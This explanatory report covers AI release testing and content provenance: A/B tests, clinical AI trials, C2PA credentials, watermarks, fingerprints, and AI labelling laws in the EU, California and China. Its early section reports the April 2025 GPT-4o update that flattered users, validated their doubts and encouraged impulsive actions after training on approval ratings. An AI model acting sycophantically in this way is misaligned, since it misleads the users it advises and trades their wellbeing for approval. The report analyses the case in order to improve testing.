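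In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and the rest another, then compares a measure such as how often they return. Statistically, this is a randomised trial. Users seldom know they are in one, and they have usually agreed only to the company's terms of use.

Calling a release a "beta" probably makes little difference under the AI Act. A company makes a system available on the market if, in the course of a commercial activity, it supplies the system for use, even free of charge. A beta chatbot that anyone in Europe can open seems to meet that definition.

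In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained in May what had gone wrong. Before the release, it had run automated evaluations, asked expert testers to try the model, and run an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and by these measures people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the company's release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

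Approval is an especially poor way to detect sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so its live test partly checked whether the model had learned to please people. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, but not whether it was good for them. Penda would have had a similar problem if it had relied on its staff survey. Every clinician with the tool who responded said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial".

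OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could try new models early, knowing that they were testing them, and comment on them.

Developers can also be wrong about where a test is taking place. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that cyber tests described to its models as simulations were in fact connected to real systems. Developers therefore need to verify a test's environment as well as state what it is.

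### How the cases compare

| | Users | Stakes | Consent | Duration | Main outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world test under Article 60 | Intended users | Decisions about jobs, credit or health, which people must be able to reverse | Specific and documented, with an exception for police | Six months, plus six if extended | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements |
| NIST pilot, field testing | 19 volunteers | None outside the test | Volunteers, under a protocol that NIST reviewed | Short sessions | Ratings by annotators and testers |
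| Silent trial | None | No effect on care | Depends on local review | No standard length | Accuracy of the model's predictions |
| Penda study, 2025 | 57 clinicians with the tool | Diagnosis and treatment | Patients' general consent form | 11 weeks | Errors that physicians found in the notes |
| Penda trial, 2026 | 52 clinicians with the tool | Diagnosis and treatment | Not compared here | 14 days of follow-up for each patient | Treatment failure |
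| GPT-4o update | A small test group, then ChatGPT's users | Advice on users' own lives | General terms of use | Withdrawal began after three days | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use |

The consent rules don't closely match the stakes. A European company would need documented consent to test a hiring tool on one applicant, even if it could easily reverse the decision, while OpenAI could give millions of people a model that encouraged impulsive actions without asking any of them to join a test. The AI Act bases its consent rules on a system's intended purpose. A general chatbot isn't designed to make any particular decision about its users, although they may ask it for advice on quitting a job or leaving a marriage.

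The tests also differ in how directly they measure harm. Only the 2026 Penda trial used the health of the people affected as its main outcome. Others relied on substitutes, such as errors in a patient's notes or a thumbs-up from a user. Substitutes are quicker to collect, and they can be useful if researchers have shown that they track the outcome that matters. At Penda, clinicians made better decisions, but patients' health didn't measurably improve in the short term. In OpenAI's A/B test, users may even have given the model good ratings because it was sycophantic.

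## What counts as content provenance in technical standards

Content provenance concerns the files that a system produces, while red-teaming and field testing examine the system itself. People may copy, crop and repost these files for years. Developers mainly use three techniques to record or recover a file's origin: Content Credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Standards bodies and companies largely agree on how each technique works, but not on which count as provenance.

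### Content Credentials

C2PA also calls a Content Credential a manifest. This signed record usually travels inside the file, and a camera or an AI image service creates it as follows:

1. The software collects statements about the file, called assertions, such as "a generative AI model created this image".
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the bytes it covers. C2PA calls this a "hard binding" because it ties the record to one exact file.
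3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, in a claim and signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have.
4. It adds the signer's certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the signer, and embeds the whole record in the file.

Anyone can then open the file in a validator, a program that recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's Trust List. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results. "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer is on the list. "Valid" means the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list, so someone who made their own certificate could presumably get this result. The third result is "No Content Credentials found".

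C2PA requires every standard manifest to state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing. If someone combines several pictures, the software should carry over their manifests so that the new file keeps their recorded history.

C2PA separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere and which the signer doesn't vouch for. If a camera maker signs the record, a caption typed in by the photographer belongs with the gathered assertions. The signature would protect the caption from later tampering without making the company responsible for it.

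### Watermarks

A watermark puts information in the content itself. In an image, for example, software slightly changes many pixels in a secret pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. The pattern can't hold much data, so it may show only that a certain company's model made the image, or it may carry an ID number that leads to a fuller record in a database.

Compression and editing damage a watermark's pattern, and unmarked images can match parts of it by chance, so the designer has to set a threshold for detection. Suppose a simple watermark consists of 64 marks, each either "up" or "down". An unmarked image will match about 32 of them by chance. If the detector requires at least 48 matches, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 26,000.

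If someone compresses a marked image so heavily that the detector has only a 75% chance of reading each mark correctly, the detector will miss the watermark about 43% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 44 would reduce this to about 10%, but the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 540. On a site that receives a million unmarked images a day, that is about 1,800 false alarms instead of 39. Real watermarks are more sophisticated, but their designers face the same trade-off between missed watermarks and false alarms.

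A company that says its images are "watermarked" may also mean any of several things. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, distinguishes robust watermarks, which should survive editing, from fragile ones, which stop working after mild changes. A robust watermark helps identify an image even after someone has edited it, while a fragile one helps show that the image was edited. Other watermarks are visible, such as a logo in the corner, and are easy to remove or forge.

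The company must also decide who can use the detector. The public can't check for the watermark if only company staff have access, but opening the detector to everyone lets attackers use it to learn how the watermark works.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. Software computes a value from an image, and the developer stores that value in a database alongside a record of the image's origin. One simple method shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each of the rest. To check an image from the web, the software computes its value the same way and looks for stored values that are nearly the same, perhaps differing in no more than five of the 64 digits.

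This tolerance lets the software recognise a resized or recompressed copy, but different images can also have similar values. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, which can require storing a small copy of every image as well as its fingerprint. The method also works only if somebody has already stored the value, so a company can't use its own database to recognise the output of someone else's model.

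Sources also differ on what counts as a "fingerprint". Microsoft's glossary includes "hard hashing", which finds only exact copies, as a form of fingerprinting. C2PA uses hard hashes to tie a credential to a file, but it defines a fingerprint as a way to identify content "or near duplicates of it". It classes fingerprints and invisible watermarks as "soft bindings" and forbids developers from using them in place of a hard binding.

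### Where three documents draw the line

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as AI 100-4, divides the technical methods into two groups. "Provenance data tracking" means recording where content came from and how it changed, and "synthetic content detection" means working out whether content is synthetic. Watermarks, visible or not, and metadata, signed or not, both belong to the first group. But the opening summary lists watermarking as an example of "labeling synthetic content", separately from tracking provenance. Someone who reads only the summary could reasonably conclude that NIST doesn't consider watermarking a provenance technique.

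C2PA defines provenance more narrowly. In version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, "provenance data" means the set of manifests for a file and for any other files that went into it. A watermark can help someone find a lost manifest, but it isn't itself provenance data. C2PA keeps this distinction in the deployment guidance it wrote after releasing version 2.4. There it notes that people often confuse the specification with watermarking and fingerprinting, and it calls a combination of all three "Durable Content Credentials".

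Young and colleagues treat provenance, watermarking and fingerprinting as three separate methods of "media integrity and authentication". Their glossary defines "provenance" both as the origin and history of content and as the method of attaching metadata about that origin and history. Every image has provenance in the first sense, even if nobody knows what it is, but an image loses its provenance in the second sense when a website deletes the metadata.

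| | NIST, 2024 | C2PA, version 2.3 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Provenance data tracking | Provenance data, if it is a C2PA manifest | Secure provenance |
| Unsigned metadata | Provenance data tracking | Not provenance data by itself | Non-secure provenance |
| Adding a watermark | Provenance data tracking, but labelling in the summary | Soft binding | Watermarking, a separate method |
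| Reading a watermark | Synthetic content detection | A way to find a manifest | Part of watermarking |
| Matching a fingerprint | Possibly provenance data tracking | A way to find a manifest | Fingerprinting, a separate method |
| Judging from the content alone | Synthetic content detection | Outside the definition | AI detection, a complement to the other methods |

The entry for NIST on fingerprints is based on a footnote in which NIST suggests that matching content against a service's stored outputs could count as another form of provenance data tracking. "Detection" also has no settled definition. NIST includes watermark detectors under synthetic content detection, while Young and colleagues reserve "AI detection tools" for software that looks for signs of AI generation without relying on a deliberate mark.

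These differences arise partly because NIST was surveying a field, C2PA was specifying a file format, and Microsoft was comparing how reliable the methods are. But a company that watermarks its images and signs nothing could accurately say that it records provenance in NIST's sense, while a customer who knows only C2PA's definition would expect the images to come with a manifest.

Unsigned metadata can cause a similar misunderstanding. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) describes the standard caption, credit and source fields that press agencies and others embed in image files. Google and Meta now read these fields to label AI images. The fields are unsigned, so anyone can edit them without leaving a trace. A label based on them is therefore much weaker evidence than one based on a signed credential, even if the two labels look the same.

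The meaning of "authenticity" varies even more. C2PA defines it as a set of facts about content that software can verify as free from tampering. Young and colleagues define "authentic media" as media from a capture device, such as a camera, that represents real-life scenes. An untouched AI image with an intact credential therefore has authenticity under C2PA's definition but isn't authentic media under Microsoft's. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use "authenticity" to mean that content truthfully represents real events, so a staged photograph would not qualify.

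### Provenance of training data

Data provenance, which concerns where training data came from, is separate from content provenance, but the two overlap in C2PA's specification. The specification allows one manifest to cover a collection of files and gives the folders of a training data set as an example. A developer could use such a manifest to show that the files in a folder are the same ones it signed earlier, but not that it had permission to use them.

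A credential on a generated image usually records the origin of the image rather than the origin of the model's training data. It can name the model that made the image without identifying any of the pictures the model learned from, so an artist couldn't use it to find out whether a company trained on her paintings. A buyer who asks an AI supplier for "provenance" should therefore specify whether that means records for the training data, the output or both.

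### The unfinished ISO standard

ISO doesn't appear to have published its version of C2PA's specification, though people sometimes call the specification an international standard. ISO's draft, ISO/DIS 22144, is catalogued as *Authenticity of Information* and reached the enquiry phase in January 2025. It was on a fast track, so a positive vote by national standards bodies in that phase would have sent it straight to publication.

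A committee of ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, recorded a "No" vote on the draft standard that March, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. The committee was satisfied with the technical details but objected to outdated references, including one to an old description of Dublin Core, a basic vocabulary for cataloguing documents. In September 2026, *Authenticity of information*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still showed only the January 2025 draft.

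A draft extension for PDF files, in ISO's *Authenticity of information*, already depends on the unfinished standard, referring to the Content Credentials format "as formalized in ISO 22144". C2PA has meanwhile released versions 2.3 and 2.4 of its own specification, so the 2025 text would already be out of date if ISO published it unchanged.

ISO published a related standard, JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617-1), in January 2025 and has marked it for revision (ISO, *Information technology — JPEG Trust — Part 1*, 2025). It is a framework for establishing trust in media, and JPEG (2024), the committee that developed it, says it builds on and extends C2PA's work. A supplier that says its credentials follow "the ISO standard" might mean either JPEG Trust or the draft.

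### One image in three places

Suppose a company's model generates a picture of a flooded street. The company attaches a signed Content Credential that records the picture's AI origin and adds a robust watermark containing an ID. It also stores a copy of the credential and a fingerprint of the picture in its database. A user uploads the picture to a website that strips metadata, and someone else takes a screenshot there and posts it elsewhere.

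| | Original file | After the upload | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded credential | Shows the signer and the AI origin | Gone | Gone |
| Watermark | Leads to the stored credential | Still leads to it | Probably still leads to it |
| Fingerprint | Matches | Matches | Probably matches, if little else is on the screen |
| Hash in the credential | Matches | Matches only if the website left the bytes it covers unchanged | Doesn't match |
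| Has provenance, NIST | Yes | Yes, in the watermark | Yes, while the watermark is readable |
| Has provenance, C2PA | Yes | Yes, through the stored manifest | Arguable: the manifest describes the original file |
| Has provenance, Microsoft | Yes | As attached metadata, no; as a history, yes, and possibly with high confidence | As attached metadata, no; as a history, yes, but with low confidence |

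After the upload, a validator that reads only embedded credentials will find nothing. One that also reads the company's watermark can retrieve the stored credential and compare its hash with the file's. Young and colleagues consider a match a high-confidence result. But many websites also compress images, which changes the file's hash and prevents a match. C2PA recommends that the hash cover other metadata where possible, such as a camera's location data, in which case removing that metadata would also prevent a match.

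The screenshot is a new file, so the hash can't match. The watermark may still link the picture to one from the company's model, but someone could have edited the picture before taking the screenshot. Young and colleagues would class the result as low confidence and advise against showing it to the public in the same way as a verified credential. The result could still be useful to an investigator who knows what it means.

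If the company had not kept a copy of the credential, the upload would have destroyed the only manifest, and the picture would have no provenance data under C2PA's definition. The watermark might still identify the company's model, which would be enough to meet NIST's definition.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, suggest measuring this kind of survival as "durability". A signal's durability is the probability that it can still be read after the changes an image typically goes through on a given route, assuming it was readable at the start:

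D = P(readable afterwards | readable beforehand)

An embedded credential does not survive on a website that strips all metadata, however strong its cryptography. If a watermark has a 90% chance of surviving each repost of an image, and the losses are independent, it has about a 59% chance of surviving five reposts (0.9^5). A company that calls its watermark "robust" should therefore state which websites and edits it tested.

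If neither the credential, the watermark nor the fingerprint provides useful information, the remaining technical option is an AI detector, which analyses the picture itself. Young and colleagues think good proprietary detectors might be about 95% accurate on images from known models when nobody is trying to fool them, but they cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors fell below 70% on difficult test sets. Jia and colleagues report that one detector, DRCT, scored 89.6% overall on a benchmark but 64.3% on re-digitised images, which had been captured again from another medium. Even a correct result would show only that the picture of the flooded street was probably synthetic, not who made it.

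### Four claims that people confuse

A credential on the picture of the flooded street might lead people to believe that a certain company signed it, that a certain tool made it, that nobody has altered it, and that the street really flooded. The evidence for each of the first three is different, and the credential provides no evidence that the street flooded.

The certificate identifies the signer, which is often a company or a device rather than a person, so a camera maker's signature doesn't show who took the photo. The identification also depends on the signer keeping its key safe and on validators detecting when it hasn't. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a case in which a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid, another validator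 showed it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect users' privacy.

The assertions supply the name of the tool. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature ties the metadata to a key and shows that nobody has changed the metadata since signing, but doesn't certify that the metadata is true. An image service that signs its own output on its own servers is well placed to identify which model made the picture. An editing program on someone's laptop may have much less information about a file the user has just opened.

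A validator uses the hash to detect changes to the file, but only those made after signing. C2PA also lets software leave parts of a file out of the hash, for instance so that a photographer can later remove the location for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The hash still protected the pixels, but a journalist checking where a photograph was taken might care more about the location.

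C2PA leaves viewers to decide whether content is true. Under its guiding principles, it does not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. A correct signature can come from a camera that photographed a staged accident or from an honest illustrator who used AI to show how the water cycle works.

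Camera makers have tried to narrow this gap. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports on an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs image data at the sensor, before other software can change it. Developers objected that someone could still photograph a screen. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's system can verify that the subject was three-dimensional. This check addresses photographs of screens, but it doesn't address the staged accident.

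### How reliable the results are

Young and colleagues worked out what a validator might find if a company used all three techniques and created and signed its images on secure servers. They listed 60 combinations of results, such as a missing credential with a readable watermark and no fingerprint match. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed. In 16 of these, the file still had an intact credential with a matching hash, and in the other four, the watermark led to a stored credential with a matching hash. A fingerprint match without either of these did not give high confidence.

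The combinations aren't equally common, so this doesn't mean that the techniques work a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield nothing until more companies adopt Content Credentials. They also trust credentials much less when they are created on an ordinary offline camera or personal computer, where the owner may be able to interfere with the software.

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US National Security Agency, examined the C2PA specifications and several validators. They concluded that C2PA meets neither of its own security claims, which are that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the protected parts of the file. They found that attackers could replace timestamps unnoticed and that different validators sometimes gave contradictory results. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot scheme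 passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to because they examine different conditions. Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, assumes secure signing and an up-to-date list of trusted signers in its high-confidence results. Golaszewski and colleagues looked at what happens when products don't meet such conditions. By May 2026, 54 products had passed C2PA's conformance programme, but the researchers say the programme relies largely on companies' self-reporting. C2PA included some of their suggestions in version 2.3, though they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

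A credential can also mislead people without containing a false statement. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, someone might use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool would correctly record that AI had modified it, but if a website showed only an "AI" label, viewers would doubt the whole scene. In the opposite case, an AI image acquires a credential that presents it as a photograph, and viewers trust it more than they would if it had no credential.

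For the first problem, Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of the image changed, with a small copy of the original where possible. A viewer could then see that the AI tool had altered a patch of sky but not the people. The second problem is harder for a viewer to spot, and the defence against it depends mostly on C2PA and its members promptly removing compromised signers from their lists.

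Experts also differ on what to conclude when a file has no credential. C2PA's guidance tells readers to treat such content "cautiously". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion from a missing one, since screenshots and most uploads remove it. The second view seems better for now, because most genuine photographs have no credential. Young and colleagues worry that people will become more suspicious of unsigned media as credentials spread, which could discredit a bystander's real video of a human rights abuse.

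## Provenance and labelling duties in the EU, California and China

Laws in the EU, California and China now require companies to attach to files some of the provenance information that technical standards describe. The laws differ on what a mark must contain, whether viewers have to see it, and what a website must do with it. All three are in force as of December 2026, although California's duties for platforms don't start until January 2027.

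| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to start marking | Since 2 August 2026, amended on 30 September; platform duties from 1 January 2027 | Since 1 September 2025 |
| Who has duties | Providers of generative AI; professional users who publish deep fakes or certain texts | Anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California; large platforms from 2027 | Services that generate or distribute content, app stores, and users who post |
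| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| What the file must contain | A mark that software can read | A hidden disclosure naming the company and system, with a time and an ID | Prescribed metadata |
| What people must see | A label on deep fakes and some texts | No label on the content itself | A visible or audible label |
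| Who must be able to read the hidden mark | Anyone who may come across the content | Anyone, through a free tool | Mainly platforms, which must check for it |
| What platforms must preserve | Nothing under the AI Act, though the Commission encourages them to keep marks | Origin data and signatures in widely adopted formats, from 2027 | Labels |

### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act divides marking and labelling duties between providers and deployers. A provider, which puts a generative AI system on the market under its own name, must mark the system's output in a machine-readable form. A deployer, which uses such a system professionally, must tell the public when an image, video or recording is a deep fake. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial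 responsibility. A person who makes a deep fake purely for private purposes can post it on social media without a label, but the system's provider must still have marked it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but regulators will probably follow them. Under the guidelines, a provider must both mark the content and give people who may come across it access to a detector with human-readable results. A company that watermarks its videos but lets only its own staff check for the watermark hasn't complied. The mark and detector together must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Robustness covers both common alterations and deliberate attacks.

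The Act also requires companies to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the guidelines interpret "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens the detector to check a file, so a person could already have watched a marked video several times by then.

EU law requires providers to mark their output to show that AI made or altered it. Providers may use signed provenance records for this, but they don't have to keep a full history of a file's origin and changes, so the law doesn't require provenance in C2PA's sense. The Commission also tells providers not to process information about who created the content.

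The voluntary code of practice, which the Commission released in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), is more specific about technique. *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from the picture-industry association CEPIC, lists two marks for providers to use, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional. According to IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), providers who sign the code also agree to keep existing metadata marks when their AI system transforms someone else's content. They are encouraged, but not required, to add richer provenance information.

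The guidelines let a provider use a single technique if it meets all four legal requirements, whereas the code expects two. Yet the Commission says in its online guide to the code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, that the code adds no obligations to the Act. Both positions can be right if no single technique yet meets all four requirements. That seems likely, since websites often strip metadata and many companies' watermarks work only with their own detectors.

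### California

California's legislature has passed three laws amending its *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942. The first, AB 853, delayed the act's effective date from January to 2 August 2026. The other two, SB 1000 and AB 2713, followed on 30 September, after the act had taken effect.

The original act required companies to include a "latent" disclosure, hidden in the content, and to offer users the option of adding a "manifest" one that people could see or hear. SB 1000 removed the requirement to offer that option. In its findings, reproduced in CalMatters' online copy of the bill, *SB 1000* (2026), the legislature warns that conflicting manifest and latent information damages trust. SB 1000 also ended any lawsuit already filed over conduct that the amended act allows, including suits over not offering the manifest option.

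The latent disclosure must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain this information directly or link to a permanent web page that does. To the extent technically feasible, it must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and work with "widely recognized industry standards". The amended act does not define "latent".

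The last two requirements are hard to meet with one technique. Content Credentials follow a published specification, but many websites strip them from uploaded files. A company's own watermark may survive the upload but follow no common standard. A watermark that links to a stored Content Credential probably comes closest to meeting both requirements.

SB 1000 also renamed the free tool that companies must provide from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The new name is better because the tool only has to recognise content from the company's own system. Users must be able to upload a file or give the tool a link.

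SB 1000 extended the act to many more companies by removing a threshold that had limited it to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The law firm Morgan Lewis had warned in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that this change could "vastly expand" the act's scope. A student who builds an image generator and puts it on a public website in California now seems to have the same duties as OpenAI, with a penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation. In August, the act exempted services that offered only professionally made television, films or video games, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes, but SB 1000 kept the exemption only for video games.

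From January, large platforms will have to detect provenance data, show users whether AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. These platforms include social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They may not knowingly strip "system provenance data", which describes the device or service that made the content rather than the user.

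The legislature changed these duties before they took effect. The earlier wording, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*, required platforms to look for data "embedded into or attached to" content. The amended version, in CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026), adds data "otherwise associated with" it. This could include a Content Credential that a platform finds through a watermark after another website has removed the original. AB 2713 also extends the ban on stripping to files that users download from the platform.

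A provider's mark may not count as "provenance data" under SB 1000, which limits the term to formats that comply with, or work with, widely adopted specifications from "an established standards-setting body". The provider's own disclosure has to meet a different test, "widely recognized industry standards". If several AI companies adopted the same watermark but no standards body had issued a specification for it, they might be right to argue that it is an industry standard and that they have therefore made a proper disclosure. A platform might also be right to argue that the watermark isn't provenance data, and could ignore or remove it.

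### China

According to Mok's *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), four government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued China's labelling measures on 7 March 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, accompanies them. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the standard came out on 28 February. The measures and the standard both took effect on 1 September 2025.

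The measures require "explicit" labels, which people can see or hear, and "implicit" labels, which software reads. The implicit label goes in the file's metadata, according to a translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The standard specifies the format of both. The measures require explicit labels on far more content than EU law does, and the label must remain when someone downloads, copies or exports a file. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) lists examples of explicit labels, including the letters "AI" as text or superscript, a spoken notice, and a rhythm in an audio recording.

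China also places duties on more of the parties that handle a file. Users who post AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. App stores must ask developers whether their app offers generative AI and check their labelling materials. According to CADE's *China's new regulations on AI-generated content labeling* (2025), platforms must build ways to detect, categorise and label AI content, and must verify and preserve existing labels. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) adds that nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or provide tools for doing so. EU law has no equivalent duty for platforms. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks, and the separate Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

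### When an edit needs a mark

Edits are harder to classify than videos generated from written prompts, which few people would dispute are AI content. A company that follows one law's list of exceptions can break another law.

California exempts "minor modifications", including cropping, resizing, and changes to brightness, contrast or colour, but sets no limit on how large these changes can be. The EU exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the content or its meaning. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include minor cropping and small colour corrections, but a change to a person's skin colour needs a mark. If a campaign used an AI tool to darken an opponent's face in a photograph, the tool's provider would have to mark the result in the EU, but could argue in California that this was only a change of colour.

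The Commission exempts background removal as standard editing, but that edit isn't on California's list, so the altered picture apparently needs a disclosure there. The Commission requires a mark on an AI-generated summary but not on an AI translation. California's act doesn't require a mark on either, because its duties don't cover text.

### One video in three places

Suppose a tourist office uses a company's AI system to make a narrated 20-second video of crowds at a lantern festival that has never taken place. The company offers its system in the EU, California and China, and the tourist office posts the video on social networks in all three.

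In the EU, the company must mark the video's pictures and soundtrack and provide a way to detect the marks. The tourist office must add a label, because the video is probably a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as resembling "existing" people, places or events, but under the guidelines it is enough that the event could plausibly exist. The office can use the code's optional EU icon, but it can't rely on the company's hidden marks, because viewers must be able to perceive the label without a special tool. The office wouldn't need to label a video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which is one of the Commission's examples, but the company would still have to mark it.

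In California, the company must add the latent disclosure and offer the free tool. The act does not require the tourist office to label the video. From January, viewers on a large platform should still be able to learn that AI made the video, if the company's data is in a format the platform must read.

In China, the company must add an explicit label and the prescribed metadata to the file. The tourist office must declare the video as AI-generated when posting it, and the platform must check the file. A private individual who posted the same video would also have to declare it in China, but would have no labelling duty in the EU or under California's act.

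| Mark or tool | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Content Credential | One of the code's two marks | Suitable format, but easy to strip | Doesn't replace the prescribed metadata |
| Watermark in pictures and sound | The code's other mark | Harder to strip, but must work with industry standards | Doesn't replace the prescribed metadata |
| Metadata under GB 45438-2025 | Not required | Not required | Required |
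| Visible or audible label | The tourist office's job | Not required | Required in the downloaded file |
| Free public checking tool | Required, or access to a shared one | Required, or a link to a suitable third-party tool | No substitute for the labels |

The company can do much of the work once for both the EU and California. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Becker's office, the experts who led the work on the code's provider section described the European rules as "aligned" with California's. That is largely true of the hidden marks and the checking tools, but less so of the information inside the marks, because the EU, unlike California, doesn't require a version number or a time. The unique identifier could also cause trouble in Europe if the company could use it to look up the customer.

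China requires separate work, and the company has to do it in the right order. If the company signs the video first and then adds the Chinese label, the hash in the Content Credential no longer matches the file. Adding the Chinese metadata afterwards can cause the same problem, if the hash covers that part of the file. The company should therefore do the following:

1. Add the explicit label to the Chinese copy.
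2. Watermark the pictures and the soundtrack.
3. Write the metadata that the Chinese standard prescribes.
4. Sign a Content Credential that contains California's required information and doesn't identify the customer.
5. Store a copy of the credential where the watermark can lead to it.

If a platform later adds its own label to the video's images, the match will break again. The stored credential would still show where the video came from, but a validator could no longer confirm that the video was unchanged.

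### Signatures and missing labels

About 190 organisations had signed the European code by the end of July, about half of them small or new companies, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The Commission's running list has 95 signatories for the provider section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It has 192 for the deployer section, including Lufthansa and the European Court of Auditors. Some organisations signed both sections.

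A company that signs is only making a promise, and that promise doesn't cover everything the company does. Meta signed the provider section, which concerns the output of its AI systems, so Facebook isn't obliged by that signature to show a label on a video that someone made with another company's system.

Google's announcement, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), refers to both Content Credentials and SynthID, the company's watermark. It names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners in promoting trust across platforms. If these companies' tools could read one another's marks, users would have fewer places to check. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Meta warned of a growing number of labels "overwhelming people", and that both Meta and Google were worried about regulatory complexity.

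Researchers can test platforms by uploading AI videos and counting how many get a label, but the failure rate depends on which law they apply. Suppose a researcher uploads 100 AI videos to a large platform next year, and the platform labels 40, all of which had provenance data in a widely adopted format. Of the 60 unlabelled videos, 25 also had such data, and 35 had only a company's own watermark.

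In California, the platform had no duty to act on those 35 watermarks. It failed on 25 of the 65 videos it had to label, or 38%. In China, where platforms must look for AI content themselves, the researcher could reasonably count the 35 as failures too, for a total of 60. Under the EU AI Act, the platform's failure rate would be zero, because a platform that only distributes other people's content has no labelling duty.

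The 25 videos carried data in an agreed format, which the platform could have read but didn't. For the 35, the companies and the platform hadn't agreed on what to read. Better engineering at the platform might fix the first problem, but the platform couldn't read a secret watermark without the company's help.

The C2PA specification made revocation checks optional, so a validator could have missed Nikon's revoked certificate and still complied.

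### Naming a standard or staying neutral

China's measures come with a specific standard. California names no standard but requires companies to use a widely recognised one, and the EU lists qualities that a technical solution must have. California's legislature described its approach as "technologically agnostic", which is only partly accurate because a company that invented a new watermark would still have to make it work with an existing industry standard.

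The best reason for neutral wording is that the technology is changing faster than legislatures can update laws. If a law had named version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, companies would have had to keep using it after version 2.4 came out, even if researchers had found faults in it, until the legislature amended the law. The Commission avoids this by tying the EU duty to the "state of the art", meaning methods mature enough for experts to accept as good practice. Providers must update their marks as practice improves, but they don't have to adopt experimental methods.

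Neutral wording also keeps the law from favouring the companies that wrote a standard. If the law required C2PA's format, a small competitor with a better method would have to persuade larger rivals such as Microsoft to change their specification.

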